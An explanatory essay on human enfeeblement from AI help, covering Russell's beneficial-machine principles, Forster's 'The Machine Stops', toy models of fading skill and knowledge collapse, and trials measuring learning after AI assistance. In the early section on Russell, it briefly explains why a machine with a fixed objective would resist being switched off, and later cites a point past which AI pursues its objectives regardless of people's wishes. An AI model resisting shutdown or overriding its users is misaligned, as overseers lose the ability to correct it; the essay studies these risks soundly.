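# Human enfeeblement and lost autonomy when machines satisfy our preferences

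## The worry and the terms it uses

Human enfeeblement is the gradual loss of people's skills, knowledge and readiness to act because machines act for them. Researchers count it among the long-term risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is somewhat unusual among those risks because it can happen even when the machines work properly and people are glad of the help they asked for.

Suppose Ruth, who owns a bakery, starts using an AI assistant. At first it answers the emails she dislikes answering. It does this well, so she lets it order the flour, then draw up the staff rota, then set the prices. By the third year it also picks her holidays and drafts her messages to the brother she has quarrelled with. She wanted each of these changes and would want them again. But she can no longer work out the price of a wedding cake on her own. When a neighbour asks whether she plans to open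 a second shop, she has no opinion until she has consulted the assistant. She can cancel it whenever she likes, but nobody in the bakery knows how to get through a week without it.

### Three principles for a beneficial machine

By one influential standard Ruth's assistant is close to a success. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposed three principles for building machines that benefit people:

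1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant these principles as a guide for researchers and developers. They address a fault he finds in most of AI, which is that engineers give a machine a fixed objective and leave the machine to pursue it. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his daughter. A capable machine with a badly stated objective would likewise do what its owner asked for, with results the owner did not want. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve its objective once it was off.

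Uncertainty about what people want removes that reason. Suppose the machine aims only to satisfy Ruth's preferences but is unsure what they are. Ruth will presumably reach for the switch only when the machine is doing something she does not want, so her reaching for it is evidence of a mistake. Letting her switch it off avoids the mistake, as the machine's objective requires. The same reasoning leads it to ask permission when it is unsure. Russell and his co-authors work this out in "assistance games", mathematical models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. Such a machine values its own survival only as a means of being useful, and it learns and serves what each person prefers without holding any ideal of how people ought to live.

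If all of this worked, an owner could still correct a machine far more capable than she is. This is why, on Russell's account, a machine that pursues human preferences looks safe, unlike one that pursues a fixed goal.

### What could still go wrong

Russell raised the difficulty himself, in the last pages of the same book. More than a hundred billion people have lived, and he estimates that they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. A civilisation could continue only if each new generation learned how to run it, because knowledge stored on paper has no effect until somebody reads it. Machines that can run things by themselves would remove the practical need to teach the next generation. Once that need has gone, Russell expects that the loss of knowledge would be very hard to reverse and that people would become passengers on an endless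 cruise run by machines. He has in mind *WALL-E*, the 2008 animated film in which people live on a spaceship whose machines feed and amuse them.

His longer illustration is Forster's (1909) short story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live alone in underground rooms and a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, baths and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music to an audience she never meets, is content with this. People's bodies have weakened. When a passenger boarding an air-ship drops his book, nobody picks it up, because at home the floor would have lifted it for him. He feels his arm to find out how the muscles failed. The Machine's designers left complete instructions, but their successors each learned only a part, and by Vashti's time nobody understands the whole. So when sighing noises interrupt the music and the bathwater starts to stink, people complain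 for a while and then get used to it. Later the beds stop arriving. The committee in charge of repairs admits that the repairing apparatus needs repair, and when the Machine finally stops, people die in the tunnels by the hundred.

Forster's story fits the worry only partly, though, because his Machine satisfies preferences only moderately well and is part of a tyranny. Vashti wants a smaller bed but cannot have one, because beds are the same size all over the world, and the authorities expel offenders to the surface, which they expect to kill them. The horror of the ending also depends on the Machine breaking down. Russell's version is harder to think about because his cruise ship never sinks, so if its passengers have lost something, they have lost it while everything works.

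Russell thinks a well-designed machine would anticipate this problem. In a 2020 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that his first principle already covers it. People do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so the machine would hold back some of its help, as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. In the book's words, "machines will say no". Russell's concern is that people are short-sighted and lazy enough to overrule the refusal. He also sees a tragedy of the commons, because years of study may seem pointless to any one person when machines already have the knowledge. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) added that exertion is tiring, so people may design machines to be a little more helpful than is good for their own long-term vigour.

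His remedy is a cultural movement that would teach people to value autonomy, agency and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, a modern counterpart of Sparta's military ethos. He concedes that this means engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with the machines' help. This is awkward for a theory in which machines learn and serve people's preferences, because someone must now change those preferences to keep the service from harming people.

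How likely the cruise ship is depends a good deal on whether people learn mainly because they must. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell argued that they do. He said that children who somehow survive alone in the woods do not grow up writing poetry or studying physics, and that grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because societies needed competent people. Without that need, the system that encourages learning might decay quickly. This is a judgement about history with no measurements to support it. Chess is some evidence against it, since people still study the game almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. But some people keeping up a pastime does not show that a population would keep the skills to run its own power stations.

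### Preferences, enfeeblement, agency and autonomy

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one way things could go over another. People show preferences in their choices, state them in words, or hold them on reflection, and the three may differ. Ruth chooses to let the assistant set her prices, but she says she would like to stay in practice. After reflection, she might conclude that she would rather have a smaller shop that she understood.

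Russell's own notion of preference is very broad and closest to the reflective one. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing in full detail a future life the viewer might lead. The viewer prefers whichever life she would pick, unless she is indifferent. Such a film would show whether Ruth ran the bakery or watched it run, so her preferences can cover how a result comes about as well as the result itself. Since nobody can watch two whole lives, the machine has to infer the ranking from behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and even inaction. He also holds that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. If what Ruth would want on reflection never shows in what she does, it can count as a preference on this view only through its effect on hypothetical choices.

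*Preference satisfaction* means that the outcome a person ranks higher happens. It requires neither pleasure nor effort on her part. If Ruth wants her brother to forgive her and he does, her preference is satisfied, whether she or the assistant came up with the words.

Writers on *enfeeblement* broadly agree on what it is but emphasize different parts of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) covers both physical and mental weakening, whether caused by AI's assistance or its interference. Its main concern is that people and institutions that decide badly will mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited, so it recommends tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect a decline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) emphasizes how enfeeblement happens, through a long run of small decisions to hand mental work to machines.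 *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds the difficulty that people could end up incapable and powerless even if the machines had only done as they were told.

In the most recent of these readings, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Rousse (2026) argues that Russell misidentifies what is most at risk. Rousse considers the capacity to care more basic than knowledge or autonomy, and treats it as a set of skills rather than as affection. A person who cares can be struck by something as important, put a vague unease into words, commit without guarantees, and keep making and answering the requests and promises through which people look after things together. These skills last only with practice, and a system that drafts the message or preselects the best option removes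 the occasion to practise them. The argument is philosophical, and Rousse offers no data showing that care declines in this way. Still, it explains why handing over the letter to Ruth's brother seems more serious than handing over the flour order, which an account based on lost know-how does not explain.

*Agency* is the capacity to form aims and act on the world to achieve them. *Autonomy* is directing one's own life by aims and judgements that are one's own. A person can have one without much of the other. Someone who has been manipulated may pursue planted aims with great energy and success, and so have plenty of agency but little autonomy. A patient confined to bed may be able to do very little, yet still direct her life by her own judgement. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) links the two closely. It describes hypothetical "happy slaves" who let a machine choose their dinner, their job and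 their vote because deciding is tiring, and it treats their lost autonomy as a basic loss of agency.

### Losing a skill, a habit, or the power to change course

Ruth has lost the skill of pricing a cake. She has also lost the habit of deciding, which shows when the neighbour asks about a second shop. And she has lost the power to change course, because she would have to close the bakery for a while to cancel the assistant. These losses happened together in her case, but they can also occur separately.

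A lost skill is the easiest of these to notice and often the least serious. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use navigation as their example in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. A sailor who has gained a GPS receiver but forgotten how to find her position from the stars has experienced *deskilling*, the loss of a particular skill through lack of practice. She still decides where to sail, and she gets there. For Sharma and colleagues, such a loss disempowers a person only when she needs the skill to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values, or act on those values. They also describe how someone can be disempowered without losing any skill. If a person who treasures a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her view, the action taken in her name is not her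 own.

The verdict on the sailor seems right, but Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by how things turn out for a person in their present situation, and deliberately exclude the person's underlying capacities. Russell worries about what happens to those capacities over generations. One sailor can forget how to navigate by the stars without losing autonomy, as long as somebody else can keep the satellites working. If nobody can, her freedom to choose a destination depends on a system that no human can repair.

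People can lose the habit of deciding for themselves while keeping the ability. The Atlantic's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* describes James Bedford, an educator at the University of New South Wales who had been using language models almost daily. One evening he was helping a woman on a train whose earphone had dropped between the seats, and his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT what to do. He knew he could work it out himself, but it unsettled him that he had thought of ChatGPT first, and he gave up AI for a month. This is a single anecdote about a man who noticed his own habit, but it makes it easier to picture the warning in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people who hand over their finances, careers and relationships may lose the ability to tell when a recommendation is bad.

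People need more than an off switch to be able to change course. Russell takes some comfort from the fact that people will be able to switch off their machines, whereas children cannot switch off their parents. But a switch is useful only to people who can manage without the machines. Late in Forster's story, they no longer can. As the lights dim, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study how the central power station in France works. Keeping up one's own skills and habits is not enough either. A baker who still prices every cake herself is also stuck if her suppliers and the staff at her bank no longer know how to deal with a human being.

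Official usage tends to blur these differences. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weakened critical thinking and memory as risks to human autonomy. Whether a weaker memory reduces a person's autonomy depends on what she needed it for.

Two related fears differ from this one. The first is that machines will seize power. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, reports Russell's description of a point past which an AI system achieves its objectives regardless of what people want. The second is that people will lose influence because the economy and other institutions can run without them. Sharma and colleagues summarise this fear from work that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025. Neither fear applies to Ruth, because her assistant obeys her and nobody has pushed her out of her shop.

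Her trouble is that the benefit and the loss come from the same use. Signs of this already appear in ordinary work. TIME (2026) describes a large Anthropic study of AI users in which lawyers reported gains in their decision-making at a higher rate than any other group, and nearly half of the lawyers had also experienced the technology's unreliability. How do acts of help that a person wants, one at a time, add up to a result she does not want? And if she feels she has lost something, even though she got what she chose every time, can a ranking of preferences express what she lost?

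## How help that is wanted each time adds up to a loss

Each week, Ruth chose to let the assistant price her cakes that week, and she eventually became unable to price one herself, which she had never chosen. If she wanted every step but does not want the result, her weekly choice must have left something out. She may have ignored the weeks beyond the next few, or what a week without practice does to her skill. Some of the harm may have fallen on other people, who had no say. And she may have overlooked how hard it would be to go back. These four mechanisms often work together, but only some of them involve a mistake by Ruth, which affects what anyone could do about them.

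### A short view and a fading skill

In this example, Ruth's skill at pricing starts at 1. Each week she can do the pricing herself or delegate it. Delegating saves her 2 units of effort but permanently multiplies her skill by 0.97. The assistant does not do everything, so Ruth still has to explain to a customer why the wedding cake is so expensive and notice when a quotation is absurd. Losing skill makes both harder, which adds a burden of 6 × (1 − skill) units a week. That is zero while her skill is intact and 6 if she has none left.

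The first delegation lowers her skill from 1 to 0.97. She saves 2 units at once, then loses 6 × 0.03, or 0.18 units, in every later week. Her total loss is 1.98 units after 11 weeks and 2.16 after 12. Delegating therefore seems worthwhile to anyone who looks fewer than about 11 weeks ahead. Someone who looks 26 weeks ahead sees a loss of 4.68 units against a saving of 2, and refuses.

Now suppose Ruth does look 26 weeks ahead, but she has to spend 28 weeks nursing her father while the assistant does the pricing. When she returns, her skill is about 0.43. She still looks 26 weeks ahead and is free to choose again. Delegating for another week would take away 3% of her remaining skill, which is now a much smaller loss. She would lose 1.99 over the next 26 weeks and save 2, so this time she accepts. A week later, the net benefit of delegating is slightly larger.

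| Delegated weeks so far | Skill | Weekly cost of missing skill | Cost over 26 weeks of one more delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.68 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 2.08 | 3.06 |
| 28 | 0.43 | 3.44 | 1.99 |
| 52 | 0.21 | 4.77 | 0.96 |

Ruth's values and foresight have not changed, but she has less skill left to lose. From the fourteenth delegated week on, she loses more each week from missing skill than she saves by delegating, so each of those weeks would go better if she had never begun. But refusing now would not bring the skill back. The harm is also slow to show, because her running total of gains and losses is still positive after six months and turns negative only in the thirtieth week.

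The example assumes that skill never returns, even with practice, and that Ruth counts 26 weeks in full and nothing after them. She also weighs each week's delegation as if it were her last. If she expected to go on delegating anyway, she would give in after 17 weeks, since later delegation would have worn away part of the same skill. Her change of mind also depends on skill fading in proportion to what is left. If every delegation removed a fixed 0.03, she would lose the same 0.18 a week each time and would keep refusing. The figures are invented. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that measured effects of AI help on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive.

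Permanent loss is the least realistic of these assumptions, and the trap can arise without it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner whose skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. The learner delegates a larger share of tasks whenever the AI's work has been better than their own. If the share stayed fixed, skill would settle at one level regardless of where it started. For instance, if fading were twice as strong as learning, a person who always delegated half the tasks would end up with a third of full skill. When the share depends on results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. Less practice makes the learner's own work worse, which makes the AI's work look better by comparison, which leads to less practice. Two people who start out almost alike can end up at opposite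 extremes, and a more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to a total loss of skill.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than they would have done without it. This result has limited generality because, in their model, a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and so overtakes an imperfect machine. Chess players do not overtake the machine, and neither do people in a growing number of other fields. If the AI is perfect, the same equations imply that everyone who delegates at all ends up with zero skill and flawless results. This outcome closely resembles Russell's cruise ship, and measuring performance would not reveal the loss of skill.

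Short-sightedness makes the loss more likely, but the loss can happen without it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies workers whose present effort determines their future skill. More AI help raises output at any given level of skill, but it also leads workers to put in less effort. Fewer of them then become skilled, and output across the whole workforce can fall. Most of the findings hold even when workers look ahead.

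The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem early on, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When engineers automate most of a job, they leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which is mainly watching the system and stepping in when it fails. The operator gets no routine practice but suddenly needs the skill in the hardest cases, and so needs more training than before. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a modern version of the problem, in which workers learn partly from the AI's failures. In this model, the rarer those failures become, the more of the work people must do themselves to keep the skill they have.

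In Ruth's example, the missing skill causes trouble every week, but the trouble can also come all at once. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the loss can stay partly hidden while the work is familiar and appear only when conditions change. Ruth might have no trouble for two years, until the price of butter doubles and the assistant's quotations stop making sense. Even a careful person would get little warning before then.

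### Costs that fall on other people

So far, Ruth's choices have harmed only Ruth. Russell calls the result of many people making such choices a tragedy of the commons, economists' term for what happens when people run down something they share because each bears only a small part of the damage.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, each person decides whether to learn a skill that machines already have. Learning takes 5 units of effort and gives the learner benefits worth 2. It also gives 0.1 to each of the 100 people, including the learner, because a town with more people who understand its systems catches more errors and teaches its children better. Someone who learns alone puts in 5 and gets back 2.1, so nobody learns. Yet if all 100 learned, each would receive 2 plus 100 × 0.1, or 12, for a net gain of 7. Seeing others learn wouldn't change the decision, because when the other 99 are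 learning, a person who doesn't learn still gains 9.9, compared with 7 for learning.

The town may not have had this problem before the machines came. Suppose that learning used to return 6 to the learner, because nobody could earn a living without it. Everybody learned, and each person came out 11 ahead. Now a machine gives everyone 4 of those 6 units whether or not they learn. Learning adds only 2 for the learner, so people stop, and each is left with just the machine's 4. Each person's gain has fallen from 11 to 4, even though they all wanted what the machine gave them and chose sensibly afterward.

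Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build an economic model on this idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard at a diagnosis learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge, but her reward comes almost entirely from treating that patient. An AI that advises on individual cases supplies the knowledge about the patient that she would have worked to get, so she puts in less effort and adds less to medical knowledge.

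The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next by the rule

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + k × effort) + d

where k × effort is what the present generation adds and d is how much a changing world makes old knowledge out of date. Whether X can fall all the way to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it drops, which economists call the elasticity of effort. When X is already small, halving it reduces the effort required to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort drops to an eighth, and knowledge goes on shrinking. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4.

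Above that line, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and sufficiently accurate AI advice causes this loss from any starting point. Below the line, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, improving the advice beyond a certain accuracy makes people worse off in the long run, even though everyone in the model reasons correctly and does what is best for themselves. Better ways of pooling what people learn always make them better off.

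Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how serious this problem is. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity on which the collapse depends. The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This drop is consistent with the model, but also with programmers doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems that also add to the common stock of knowledge. If people did so systematically, the mechanism would fail.

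The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge, which is already untrue where a computer can check the answers, as in formal proof. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension, where machine-generated knowledge keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero and encourages human effort, but more accurate personal advice still reduces that effort. The total collapse in their title is therefore the least secure part of their argument. The decline in human learning depends on fewer assumptions and is the part relevant to enfeeblement.

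Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, also objects that the model assumes generations don't overlap and that everyone within a generation is identical and wants the same things. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know and a few enthusiasts who learn regardless of the reward. Robbins argues that including the older people would change the model's results about stability. That seems a fair criticism of this model, but overlapping generations do not remove the danger in general.

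Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models such an overlap. Novices learn tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down, by working alongside experts. They have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills, so they do routine work in exchange for training. When machines take over that work, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. The best experts have little reason to prevent this, since they would not receive the future earnings of the people they trained. Growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

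Ide also identifies an opposing effect. If automation lets a leading expert run more projects, more novices may learn from the best. He judges that early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful effect better, though no one has yet tracked where the displaced novices go. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) derive a condition for apprenticeships to survive, based on the ratio of the value of a trained graduate working with AI to the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, masters have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

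### Loss that is hard to reverse

A person who has lost a skill can usually relearn it from someone who kept it, but if everyone in a society has lost it, nobody is left to teach it. Russell observes that civilisation has survived so far only because each generation relearned its knowledge and skills. No generation could safely stop doing so, because that knowledge has never existed in a form that could be used without people.

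In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of general knowledge, when effort is very elastic, there is a critical level of knowledge below which the stock keeps falling. The best policy for a society in this decline is for a regulator to withhold all AI advice until people have rebuilt their knowledge, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy. This works only if knowledge is still above the critical level that applies without AI advice. Below that level, knowledge keeps declining even after the advice is withdrawn, because people know too little for learning to be worth the effort.

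In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell feared that the wish to learn would decay, along with the schools and careers that reward it. The knowledge itself should still be available to anyone who wanted it, because a machine that can run a power station can probably also teach someone how it works. "Lost knowledge" therefore seems a slightly misleading name for the danger. People's wishes may also change as they get used to being helped.

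Even if a generation still wanted to take over from its machines, each person would need about ten years of learning, by Russell's figure, to reach a competence the machines already offered without that effort. Each would have the same reason to leave the work to others as the people in the town of 100, and would have to put in more effort first.

### Which of these are mistakes

Ruth's choice is a mistake by her own standards if she would reject it after learning the facts and thinking about what she wants. The clearest case is a factual error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using the AI makes the misjudgement worse. If delegating the pricing saved Ruth 1 unit instead of 2, it would be worthwhile only to someone who looked less than six weeks ahead. If Ruth looked eight weeks ahead and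 believed in the larger saving, she would be delegating against her own interest.

It is harder to say whether taking a short view is a mistake. People often give too much weight to the near future, which *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes as a robust theme in research on choices over time. If Ruth, thinking calmly, cares about her life next spring as much as her life next week, then a choice that ignores next spring is a mistake, but if she is selling the bakery in a month, looking only four weeks ahead is sensible.

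A person can let a skill fade without making a mistake. In the case where Ruth came back after 28 weeks, she did her sum correctly, although she would still have refused if she had looked a full year ahead. Likewise, she can risk an irreversible loss without making a mistake if she sees the risk and accepts it. She does make a mistake if she treats a permanent loss as temporary or forgets that she might later want that second shop.

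Costs that fall on other people are the hardest to remove, because they involve no mistake. Everyone in the town of 100 could know all the figures and still not learn. The same thing happens inside firms. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses the "augmentation trap" described earlier by the researchers Caosun and Aral, in which AI leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than no AI would have. The trap arises when whoever decides how to use the AI looks less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what the skill is worth to her. In the 2026 paper's version, which concerns whole cohorts of workers, the manager reads the accounts correctly and sees only favourable figures, because the accounts don't record the loss.

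Better information can correct a mistake, but it would not change what the town does, because the town needs some way of acting together. A tax of 3 on everybody, used to pay each learner 3, would be enough, because learning alone would then return 5.1 for a cost of 5. Russell's cultural movement would change the same calculation by making people value the learning itself more highly.

### People have always depended on tools and on one another

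Ruth has never learned to mill flour or perform surgery. She specialised in baking cakes instead, just as the miller and the surgeon specialised in their own work. This division of labour is a large part of why people are much less poor than they used to be. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, and few people regret it. Kallel and El Louadi mention that people have long raised similar alarms about new technologies. Why should it be a loss for Ruth to let a machine set her prices, if it wasn't one to leave the milling to a miller?

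Much of this objection is correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that the calculator worries people so little because it is very reliable, it replaces a narrow skill, and its errors usually do little harm. By those criteria, Ruth can hand over the flour order without worry. But an assistant that sets her prices, plans her year and writes to her brother replaces a broad range of skills, and some of its errors would be harmful.

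Another problem with the objection is that under the division of labour, specialists keep the skill that others give up. When bakers stopped milling, millers still knew how. They earned their living by it, so learning to mill was still worth the effort, and they trained the next millers. In the example of the town of 100, the division of labour keeps the learner's own return above 5 for somebody. A machine that does the work better and more cheaply than any miller can push that return below 5 for everybody, and the skill then dies out among humans.

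Fan describes how earlier technologies took over simpler mental work and schools responded by moving pupils up to work that machines could not do. AI can do the higher-level work too. In a set of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant that Fan cites, students handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%) far more often than simpler kinds of thinking. Fan does not conclude that AI has eroded learning across the population, since no existing measurement could detect it. New kinds of work may also emerge above the old ones. But the history of earlier tools is weaker evidence than it looks, because people then always had a next level to move up to.

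A bolder version of the objection holds that Ruth has lost nothing, because a tool that a person uses constantly can become part of her own thinking, and Ruth has only moved some of her skill into the assistant. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) lists the usual conditions for this as reliability, routine availability and acceptance by default, and finds that workplace assistants are beginning to meet them. It also points out that the organisation running such an assistant, rather than the worker, controls it. Ruth owns the bakery, but another company can change the assistant overnight. Acceptance by default is also a problem in itself, because the less Ruth checks the advice, the better the assistant qualifies as part of her mind and the less able she is to tell when it is wrong.

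Dependence on machines is not bad in itself. If twenty people in a town of a hundred still understood the pricing and were willing to teach it, the other eighty could probably forget it. But we can't tell from the history of flour mills and calculators which skills need people to preserve them, or how many people each would need.

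## What experiments show about skill after AI help

The figures for Ruth's fading skill were invented, but several research teams have now given people AI help, taken it away and measured what they could do alone. They test people without the help because results achieved with it are a poor measure of skill. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does a task while practising it, from *learning*, the change that lasts after a delay and in new conditions. As Fan points out, either can rise without the other, so Ruth's quotations could improve every month while she learned nothing about pricing. People often learn less from practice that feels smooth than from practice in which they have to recall things, check themselves and correct their own mistakes.

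### Less practice, less learning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In Experiment 1, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and about half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could press a "skip" button on any problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect pay.

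Experiment 2 repeated the test with 667 people, and Experiment 3 used reading passages with 201 people. The table gives the results on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
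| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 has a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, so that everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The control group shrank from 163 to 120, while the AI group shrank only from 191 to 185. If the AI group had the same share of weak solvers as the control group, about 44 of them stayed in. Suppose those 44 solved none of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the controls. The AI group would then have averaged 56%, almost exactly its actual score. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the flaw could explain nearly the whole gap between the groups.

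In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared, and excluded people based only on that test and an attention check. The two groups then lost similar shares, 12% and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared at the same point as the AI. With these fixes, the gap in solving fell from 17 percentage points to 6. This effect is small but probably real, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant, as chance would produce one that large about 25% of the time.

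The claim about persistence therefore rests mostly on the reading trial, where the AI group skipped roughly 20 problems in total and the control group two or three. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. These trials didn't test either idea directly, and a simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had just practised on problems whose answers many in the AI group had copied.

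*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then took a closed-book exam with problems very like the practice ones. Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had an ordinary chat window connected to GPT-4. A third set of classes used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

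Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chat and 127% higher with the tutor than with the textbook. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, a drop of about 5 marks from a low average of 32 out of 100. Pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had never had AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower marks. One was that pupils had learned the ordinary chat's mistakes, since it gave a correct answer only about half the time. But its mistakes in reasoning on a practice problem made little difference to how those pupils did on the matching exam problem. The other was that pupils used the chat as a crutch, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" Pupils who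 had used the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Someone in Ruth's position might well misjudge whether the help was harming her.

Adults learning at work can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

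The AI group did not save a significant amount of time on average, and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. All 26 of them finished both tasks, though, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning from AI agents that do the work by themselves, because even writing a question makes a person think about the problem. In their first pilot study, about 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in a second, after a stricter warning, about a quarter still did.

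Something similar seems to have happened outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is an observational study of a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI can easily answer with problems it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems that AI could answer. According to Fan's summary, their later scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the cause is less certain than in a trial. But a drop in diligence alone would not easily explain why their unsupervised scores rose.

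### Losing a skill people already have

The people in these studies were learning something new or practising something they half knew, whereas Ruth could already price a cake. Most of the direct evidence on whether AI help wears away an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

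Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%.

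A drop of six percentage points matters because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers. But the number of advanced adenomas did not fall, and the doctors found eight cancers after AI was introduced, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to prove that the doctors missed only minor growths.

The main weakness of the study by Budzyń and colleagues is that it had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months but never had AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients as other possible explanations for the fall. The mix did change, with more men, who have adenomas more often, and slightly younger patients, who have them less often. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason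 for referral. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

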